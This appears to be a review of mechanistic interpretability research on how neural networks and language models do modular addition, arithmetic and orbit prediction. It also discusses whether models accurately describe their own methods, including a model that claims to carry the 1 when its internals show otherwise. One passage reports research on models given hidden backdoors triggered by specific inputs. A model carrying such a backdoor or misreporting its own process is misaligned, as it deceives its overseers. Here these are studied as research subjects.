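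They then compared the formula with the network step by step. According to the formula, certain weighted sums of the neurons should equal cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and these waves explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in those sums. The complete formula, with only five fitted numbers, explained 95 percent of the variation in all 1.4 million of the network's scores (113 for each pair of inputs).

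Even with a close fit, the network might depend on the remaining 5 percent, so the researchers replaced parts of the network with the formula and removed frequencies from it. The table gives the loss, a measure of error that is near zero when the network is confident and right. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
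| Formulas with a single frequency replace 433 of the 512 neurons | 0.00000025 |
| The complete formula replaces the scores | 0.00000005 |
| The scores keep only the five key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| The neurons' output loses the ten directions for the key frequencies | 5.27 |

Removing the key frequencies makes the network do worse than guessing, but removing all the other frequencies, which the rule leaves out, slightly improves its performance. Most of the ablations described in earlier sections tested only whether removing a property did damage. This one also tested whether the network needed anything outside the rule.

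The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights. These used the same kind of formula with three or four frequencies, but the frequencies were different. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network ends up with. The formula describes some networks less completely. It explained 64 percent of the variation in scores for a network trained on 80 percent of the sums, and between 71 and 74 percent for three networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training.

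### Measuring progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues knew the final rule, so they could measure how much of it was already present in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its scores keep only the key frequencies. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when its scores keep everything except those frequencies.

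For the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, as the network memorised sums without using the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the ordinary losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose, so the network was coming to depend on the key frequencies even for sums it had memorised. The restricted loss also began to fall. Accuracy on new sums jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the weights shrank sharply. The researchers argue that the rule can produce the right answers with smaller weights than memorising can, so weight decay removes the memorised answers once the rule is in place. The network had therefore learned most of the rule well before its accuracy on new sums jumped.

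Barez and colleagues report that a similar account, in which a memorising circuit competes with a more efficient general one, correctly predicted a new effect called ungrokking, where a network that has generalised loses the ability to do so. But they point out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance, which is to calculate the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest. Even this version requires knowing that the network will use waves, and none of the measures predicts when the jump will come.

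### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rule described so far the clock. It has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because it scales the information it moves by a weight that depends on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained two networks to add modulo 59, one with normal attention and one with attention fixed at a constant. Both learned to add perfectly, but the network with constant attention seemed to use a different method, which they call the pizza.

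The pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the line identifies the sum. The line lies at half the angle of the sum, and a midpoint can fall on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. This doubles the angle and gives the same result on both sides. The neurons output zero for negative inputs, so two of them can compute an absolute value between them. The two methods give these scores:

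- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face, 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The clock algorithm gives the right answer a score of 1 both times. The pizza algorithm gives it 0.97 for 0 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because 10 and 3 are almost opposite each other and their midpoint is near the centre. For 2 + 8 the midpoint is exactly at the centre, and every answer scores zero. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

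A probe for the sum can't distinguish these networks. Each network's output layer computes its scores as weighted sums of the last activation, and the highest score is always for the right answer, so a linear probe on that activation can reach 100 percent accuracy on both. Probes for the two inputs don't help either, because both networks begin by placing the numbers on circles. Copying the whole last activation from one addition problem into another would also change both networks' answers in the same way.

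Zhong and colleagues found three measurements that do separate the two:

- **Dependence on the difference.** In the pizza, the score of the right answer depends on a − b. They divided the typical spread of this score among pairs with the same difference by its spread over all pairs. The result was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the one with normal attention.
- **Symmetry.** The pizza uses only the sum of the two numbers' activations, so a small change to either has the same effect on a score. In the clock, the effect of changing one number's activation depends on the other number. The similarity between the two effects, where 1 means identical, was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with normal attention.
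- **A single circle.** With all but one circle removed, the accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to zero at certain differences between a and b. The accuracy of the other network did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the first network's scores, and the clock formula 75 percent.

Researchers can test a modular addition network on every possible input, but even if all its answers are correct, it could be using at least two different rules. Which rule it uses matters when someone changes the network, because the rules would then lead to different mistakes.

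There may be more than two rules. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task in these experiments arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, most of which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a description that covers both the clock and the pizza. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. On this account, a network does something similar but less exact. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle, and only the right answer belongs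 to every group. In the example of 10 + 3, the top scores at k = 1 go to 0, 1 and 2, and those at k = 5 go to 1, 6 and 8.

The account predicts that the number of frequencies a network learns will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Counts from trained networks of three designs closely fitted a logarithmic curve. McCracken and colleagues leave open why one-layer networks without a trainable table of number vectors learn every available frequency instead.

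In a later paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) go further and argue that the clock does not occur in practice. They examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. The inputs to its neurons at one frequency formed a flat disc, as expected for the pizza, with two dimensions explaining more than 99 percent of the variation. In 703 networks with constant attention and 703 with normal attention, the neurons usually responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle. This suggests that the neurons do most of the multiplying and that attention plays a smaller part than Zhong and colleagues thought.

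In their own measurements, however, the two designs' symmetry scores remained far apart overall, although some individual networks had similar scores. The results are good evidence that the networks share an early step and weaker evidence that they compute everything the same way. The answer also depends on what the rule is supposed to predict. The description based on remainders predicts how many frequencies a network needs, but not which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because it doesn't specify how the network combines its two inputs.

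### The same circuit in a longer task

The trigonometric rule also appears in networks that do more than add two given numbers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19", where it must look up b before adding modulo 59. They left about 30 percent of number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing whenever c was 1. The network still got 99.4 percent of these held-out cases right.

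The first layer labels each number with the name of its variable. In the second layer, attention uses these names to find the two numbers to add, and the MLP adds them with the familiar waves. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition circuit and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, it got 99.94 percent right. Linear probes could predict the answer from the activation just after the MLP but not just before it, which helped to locate the step where the network does the addition.

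The network first learned to add numbers and later to look up variables, and it used the same addition circuit for both. The researchers analysed this mechanism mainly in one training run. A second run showed similar jumps in accuracy at different times.

### Why this rule could be recovered

This task was unusually well suited to analysis because the main network was small enough for researchers to inspect every neuron, and they could run it on every possible input. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual work. Larger models may also do the same task differently. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that, for sums involving hours or days of the week, Llama-3.1-8B first does ordinary addition and then converts the result.

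The researchers also had the right mathematics available. The weights look orderly only after a Fourier transform, and the identities that explain them are centuries old. An earlier study of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime lacked a suitable description and, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), found all frequencies in use and no clear pattern. But multiplication becomes addition when every nonzero number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed a transformer's weights with waves that follow the order of these powers instead of the usual order of the numbers, and described the network's method as another clock.

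## How language models add and how they say they add

The networks in the previous section learned only modular addition. A language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text, and people can also ask it how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". They also traced the model's internal activity and found that it had used a different method.

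### Attribution graphs

Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of how features affected one another as the model produced a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it predicts the MLP layers' output instead of reconstructing an activation. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

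The substitute is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The final outputs then match exactly, and the input to any feature t becomes a simple sum:

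hₜ = Σₛ aₛ wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t. Tokens and corrections contribute in the same way. Feature t becomes active if its input passes a threshold. Each product aₛwₛₜ is the weight of one arrow in the graph, so an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 1.5 give an arrow of weight 3. A program then removes the least influential features, and the researchers group the remaining ones by meaning.

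Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the substitute may compute the same output differently. The graph does not explain the corrections or why the model moved information from one position to another. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successful cases.

### Two paths to 95

The researchers ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each addition feature's activation on a grid to see what it responds to. A feature for the size of the sum appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

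For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other works out the last digit, with features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number between 86 and 104 that ends in 5. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because an estimate of the whole sum already includes the extra ten.

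Both paths go through what the researchers call lookup-table features, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues show why a model built this way needs an intermediate step. Before the threshold, a feature's input is a contribution g(a) from the first number plus a contribution h(b) from the second. Suppose a single feature responded to every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two pairs add up to

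g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3)

which is also the total for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two pairs are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be above it as well, even though their sums are 4 and 6. A feature for the sum therefore has to collect the results of earlier features that each recognise particular combinations.

### Suppressing and swapping digits

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values and letting the model finish.

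| Suppressed features | Model's answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | 98 |
| "Ends in 9" | 91 |
| Lookup table for 6 and 9 | Spread over a range of about five numbers |
| "The sum ends in 95" | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path and left most of the size path intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. These results support the claim that the two paths are separate.

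The exact answers are harder to interpret. An answer of 98 makes sense if the model added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The simple account doesn't explain 98 either, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to 92. Something more precise than "near 92" must help fix the tens digit, and the full graph contains a path of intermediate precision.

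The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as astronomical tables, columns of costs and journal citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Swapping features is a more convincing test than suppressing one because the researchers could work out the new last digit in advance.

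They also computed a graph for the conversation in which the model described carrying the 1, and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. The description was partly right, because the model does look up 6 + 9. The graph showed no sign of a carry, but since it leaves part of the computation unexplained, it can't rule one out.

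### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models with public weights, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, which answered between 77 and 98 percent of two-number sums correctly. They found that the models represent each number as a point on several circles at once, as the small network did for modular addition. Going once round a circle takes 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, depending on the circle. The activations also contain a straight line along which numbers increase, and a circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

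With this arrangement, a model can add two numbers by adding their angles. Each step is 36 degrees on the circle of 10 and 3.6 degrees on the circle of 100.

| | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 216° | 129.6° |
| 59 | 324° | 212.4° |
| Total, less full turns | 180° | 342° |
| Number at that angle | 5 | 95 |

As in the small network, the two circles compensate for each other, and there is no need to carry. The numbers 94, 95 and 96 are close together on the circle of 100. The circle of 10 separates them but can't distinguish 95 from 85.

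Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix by giving them a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activation with a helix for the right one. They then measured how much the right answer's score rose. In GPT-J, copying in the whole activation from the correct sum raised the score by 8.34. A helix with nine components raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the principal components worked better than the helix, so the activations probably contain structure that the helix doesn't capture.

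Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the stages of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention moves the helices of the two numbers to the last position, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm, but acknowledge that they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the evidence doesn't distinguish the clock from a related algorithm such as the pizza. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

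### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argued that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide with a "bag of heuristics", like the one proposed for Othello-GPT.

Researchers copied the activations of single neurons from one arithmetic problem into another to find which ones mattered. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5 percent) in each of the last sixteen layers were enough for nearly all of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to a property of one input, such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little to the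 score of the right answer, 158, and their combined effect is large.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into such types. They assigned a neuron to a type if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with the problems the type should cover. When they switched off all the neurons in one type, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem did much more damage than switching off the same number from types that didn't apply.

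The account explains mistakes less well. The researchers expected the model to fail on problems that too few heuristics covered, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right. The matching neurons pushed the right answer only slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong.

In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B, the heuristics developed gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of training. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier method that the heuristics replaced. The small modular networks, by contrast, memorised sums first and later switched to waves.

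### Two descriptions of one mechanism?

The helix and heuristics accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave with a period of 2. A neuron that responds to a last digit can combine waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and one that responds to a range can use the helix's straight line or its wave with a period of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted such waves to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75 percent of its performance. The helix may therefore describe how the model stores numbers, while the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them.

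Ameisen and colleagues take a similar view of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its size path and last-digit path resemble the large and small circles, and many of its features resemble the heuristics. They also found features that waves don't describe well, such as one for sums that begin with 9. Nikankin and colleagues also accept that the models use waves but consider them only part of the mechanism.

The accounts still differ on the middle of the calculation. In the helix account, the model builds one representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. In the heuristics account, many neurons each push towards their own set of answers, and no single variable needs to hold the sum. The results of existing interventions fit both accounts. Neurons that read a particular part of a helix would also matter most for particular sums, and many separate pushes could add up to a pattern that a helix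 fits well.

A sharper test would rotate the helix for the sum by one step on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 while leaving the rest unchanged. If later layers read a single helix, the last digit of the answer should go up by one whatever the two numbers were. If they rely on many unrelated detectors, the effect should vary from sum to sum.

### The search for a carry

Neither account includes a carried 1, but a probe can detect one. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to tell whether a three-digit sum involves a carry from the ones, tens or hundreds. By layer 19 of 32, the probes were right almost 100 percent of the time for each carry, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, probes for the sum itself were also nearly 100 percent accurate by that layer. The carry might be readable only because the model has already worked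 out the answer, and Yan's probes can't show whether the model used the carry to get there.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether two language models use a carry when they add. The test is part of *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods of finding variables and mechanisms inside language models. The proposed algorithm is the one children learn at school, in which the carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. They searched for this variable with several methods, including distributed alignment search, and scored each by interchange, which means copying the variable's value from one sum into another and checking the model's answer. For example, 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 doesn't, so copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

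The researchers' initial search for the carry in Llama-3.1-8B could not distinguish it from the tens digit of the answer. They found something in the middle layers, at the last position, that changed the answer as the carry should when they copied it from one sum to another. For this test they had chosen pairs of sums that differed in the carry and as little else as possible, such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. The first sum is 92, and removing its carry should give 82. The second sum is also 82, so copying the tens digit of its answer would have the same effect as copying its carry.

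Testing randomly chosen pairs can distinguish the two possibilities. In the earlier example, copying the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should give 32, while copying the tens digit of its answer, 77, should give 72. On random pairs, Mueller and colleagues report "a total failure". They conclude that the first result probably came from the tens digit of the answer.

The overall scores combine pairs with the same carry and pairs with different carries. With alignment search, the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B matched the school algorithm 65 percent of the time. Even this is less impressive than it sounds, because an intervention that does nothing is right on the half of random pairs that have the same carry. The results for the other model, Gemma-2-2B, were no better than chance.

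These results are evidence against the models storing the carry along a few directions, at least at the two prompt positions the researchers searched. The models may have no carry variable, as the helix and heuristics accounts would suggest, or they may store one in a nonlinear form. A nonlinear form is hard to test for because flexible maps can fit almost any algorithm.

### Labels that miss the mechanism

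Grouping and naming the features in one attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had the language model GPT-5 mini do this for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. GPT-5 mini first wrote a short description of each feature in Gemma-2-2B, based on five examples of text that activated the feature and the tokens it made more or less likely. It then grouped the descriptions and named the groups.

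This worked well for questions such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model must identify Texas before answering "Austin". The automatic groups included the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 such questions.

Patel and colleagues then tried about 200 addition problems. They tested the resulting groups by giving a language model a description of one group and ten feature descriptions, only one of which belonged to that group. It picked the right one 87 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a similar test with passages of text, it scored 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

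Another language model sorted the names of all 1,885 groups by what they referred to.

| What the name refers to | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the input, such as "plus sign" | 1,228 | 65% |
| Producing a number | 542 | 29% |
| A mechanism of arithmetic | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

The tests measure whether the features in a group belong together and whether the group's description fits them. A group of features for plus signs can easily pass without showing how the model adds.

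One likely reason for the gap is the evidence GPT-5 mini was given. Lindsey and colleagues could recognise the lookup table for 6 and 9 because they had plotted its response to 10,000 sums. Someone who saw only a few passages of ordinary text might reasonably have labelled it "years in citations". The choice of model may also have contributed. The two-path account comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gemma-2-2B reads numbers one digit at a time and got only 65 percent of additions right in Mueller and colleagues' tests, so the same mechanism may not be there to label.

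### When a model can report what it has learned

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a method of addition from its training data that it apparently did not use. Sherburn and colleagues found that GPT-3 also failed to describe the rules it had learned for classifying strings of words. Other experiments have had more success in getting models to describe their learned rules.

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, further trained language models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options in economic decisions or writing insecure computer code. The examples never described the behaviour, but the models could often do so afterwards. One trained on insecure code stated that the code it wrote was insecure. The researchers also gave some models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. These models could sometimes report having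 a backdoor, but by default they could not say what the trigger was.

A possible explanation is that such behaviours match traits that people have ordinary words for. The training text contains many descriptions of cautious or reckless people, and training a model on reckless choices may strengthen something that affects both its choices and how it describes itself. Adding with a rough estimate and a last digit has no such familiar description, while the training text contains many explanations that mention carrying the 1. An arbitrary rule about strings of words doesn't match a trait either.

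In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested self-reports that models could not easily base on a familiar trait. They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. Randomly generated weights determined the right choices. For flats, for example, natural light might count for much more than quiet surroundings. The models saw only the options and the choices in training, but they could then report the weights with some accuracy. Training them on correct reports about some decisions also improved their reports about others.

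*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) applied this kind of training to internal activity. It trained models to describe what their features respond to, how changing an activation would affect the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer, using existing interpretability methods to supply the correct answers. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that models explaining themselves drew partly on information that other models can't obtain as easily.

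A model trained this way can only be as informative as the explanations it learns from. If those explanations labeled addition features "plus sign", for example, the model could learn to reproduce the labels accurately and still reveal nothing about how it adds. Its reports would have the same weakness as Patel and colleagues' automatic labels.

A correct report may also have little to do with the process that produced the decision. A model could generate a few hypothetical choices and infer from them how much weight it gives each factor, much as an outside observer would. A stricter criterion requires the decision and the report to depend on the same internal structure. If they do, an intervention that reduces the weight a model gives to natural light should change both its choices and the weight it reports.

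The same approach would work for addition. Researchers could replace the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, so that the model's calculation favours 98, and then ask how it adds 36 and 59. They would have to leave the original answer of 95 in the conversation, because the model might invent an explanation for 98 if that answer appeared there. If it still described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, its explanation would not depend on the feature that changed its arithmetic.

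## Planetary orbits predicted without the law of gravity

The studies of addition looked inside a model for its method. Another approach is to teach a trained network new tasks and see which rules it picks up easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer that predicts planetary orbits. Its predictions were almost perfect, but when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity.

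There are at least two ways to predict an orbit. Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Anyone who knows the ellipse, and how fast the planet moves along it, can continue the curve without knowing its cause. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between any two bodies:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For one planet and one star, both methods give the same orbit, so accurate predictions can't show which method a network uses.

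### The orbit model

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence listed the positions of these bodies at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer with 109 million weights could predict the next position as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. They never gave the transformer masses, speeds or forces.

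On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Planets don't move far in a week, so a program that always repeats the last position is a better comparison. One step ahead, the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than this program's, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

Nothing in the training data favoured Newton's method over Kepler's. The simulated planets did not pull on one another, and the researchers calculated their positions by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time.

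### The inductive bias probe

A few examples never determine a rule completely, so every learner favours some ways of filling the gaps over others, a preference called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that if a network has learned the states behind its data, it should favour rules that depend on those states. Their test, the inductive bias probe, changes the network's weights, unlike the probes in earlier sections.

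1. Choose the candidate states, such as the positions, velocities and masses of the planets.
2. Create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Collect the copies' answers to inputs outside those datasets.
5. Compare them with the answers of an oracle, a learner that receives the states directly.

The researchers' simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token is "left", "stay" or "right". The state is the walker's current position, and each dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. Suppose the new inputs are these three:

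- A: right, right, left (ends at position 2)
- B: right, stay (ends at position 2)
- C: right, right (ends at position 3)

The table shows how two imaginary learners might answer after training on four datasets. One tracks the position, and the other only counts how often "right" occurs.

| Dataset | Position learner: A, B, C | Counting learner: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
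| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Two measures summarise such answers. R-IB measures whether a learner respects the states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. If m(x) is the answer to input x and φ(x) is its state, then

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) for pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

The position learner always gives A and B the same answer, so its R-IB is 1. Its D-IB is 0.5, which is the highest that can be expected because the random labels of two positions agree half the time. The counting learner has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

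For orbits, the outputs are numbers, so the researchers measured how close the answers to two inputs were across N datasets:

I(x, x′) = −(1/N) Σ (m(x) − m(x′))²

The test used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and every output was a weighted sum of the six numbers that describe a planet's state. If the network had relied on the state, its answers would have been similar for the same pairs of orbits as the oracle's were. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

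This result concerns the state, not the law of gravity. A network that merely continued ellipses would need much the same state, because a planet's position and velocity, together with the masses, determine its ellipse. Predicting forces is a more direct test of Newton's law.

### Five formulas for gravity

In the first force experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 percent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In the second, they trained it to predict only the size of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems and two known forces from each of the 1,000 test systems.

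The researchers then used symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of variables and operations, such as addition, multiplication and sines, and looks for a short formula that fits the predictions well. They ran it on five samples of 1,000 predictions and called each sample a galaxy. In the table, m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
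|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

An oracle that based each prediction on the two most similar known states did much better. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples.

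Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression was probably fitting noise, so the formulas are better evidence that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law than that they follow five other laws. No simulated planet had more than a thousandth of the sun's mass, so the formula for galaxy 2 is practically constant at 0.54. The formulas for galaxies 3 and 4 contain 1/m₁, which is at least 1,000, so their values swing up and down with tiny changes in the planet's mass. The five galaxies were also random samples from the same test set, and the same network made all the predictions.

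The oracle also had an advantage because it received the masses. A planet's motion reveals its star's mass but very little about the planet's own mass, which was at most 0.2 percent of the star's. The two known forces from each test system could in principle make up for this, since either one fixes the product m₁m₂. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses visibly affect the motion. Symbolic regression on its predictions still gave an incorrect formula, m₁/eʳ.

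A smaller experiment shows why a failure to extrapolate is weak evidence that a model lacks the law. The researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times, without telling them that the ten values were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other times were poor, although all three could have stated Newton's law if asked.

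### The same test on Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive bias probe to networks of five designs, trained on the walker's moves or on Othello. The table compares the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that processes one token at a time. The networks labeled "untrained" had random weights when they started training on the small datasets.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
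|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The trained Othello transformer almost always predicted legal moves, but training lowered its D-IB and did not raise its R-IB. This is surprising, because linear probes can decode the board from Othello-GPT and editing the board changes its predictions. One explanation is that the adapted network groups boards by their legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for two different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five designs showed the same pattern.

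The D-IB measure may explain part of the result, because it treats any two boards as equally different even if they differ by only one disc. A learner that represents every board perfectly but gives similar answers for similar boards would lose points.

Training on Othello did help with more natural questions about the board, so the network had evidently learned something it could use in a new task. After further training to say which player has more discs, the transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started untrained. Across the designs, networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on such questions.

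### What retraining does to the network

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network had encoded the force and that further training destroyed this information. They repeated the experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force on 50 test sets with physical settings outside the training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
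|---|---|
| Linear regression on the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Retraining only the last layer | 0.65 |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 |

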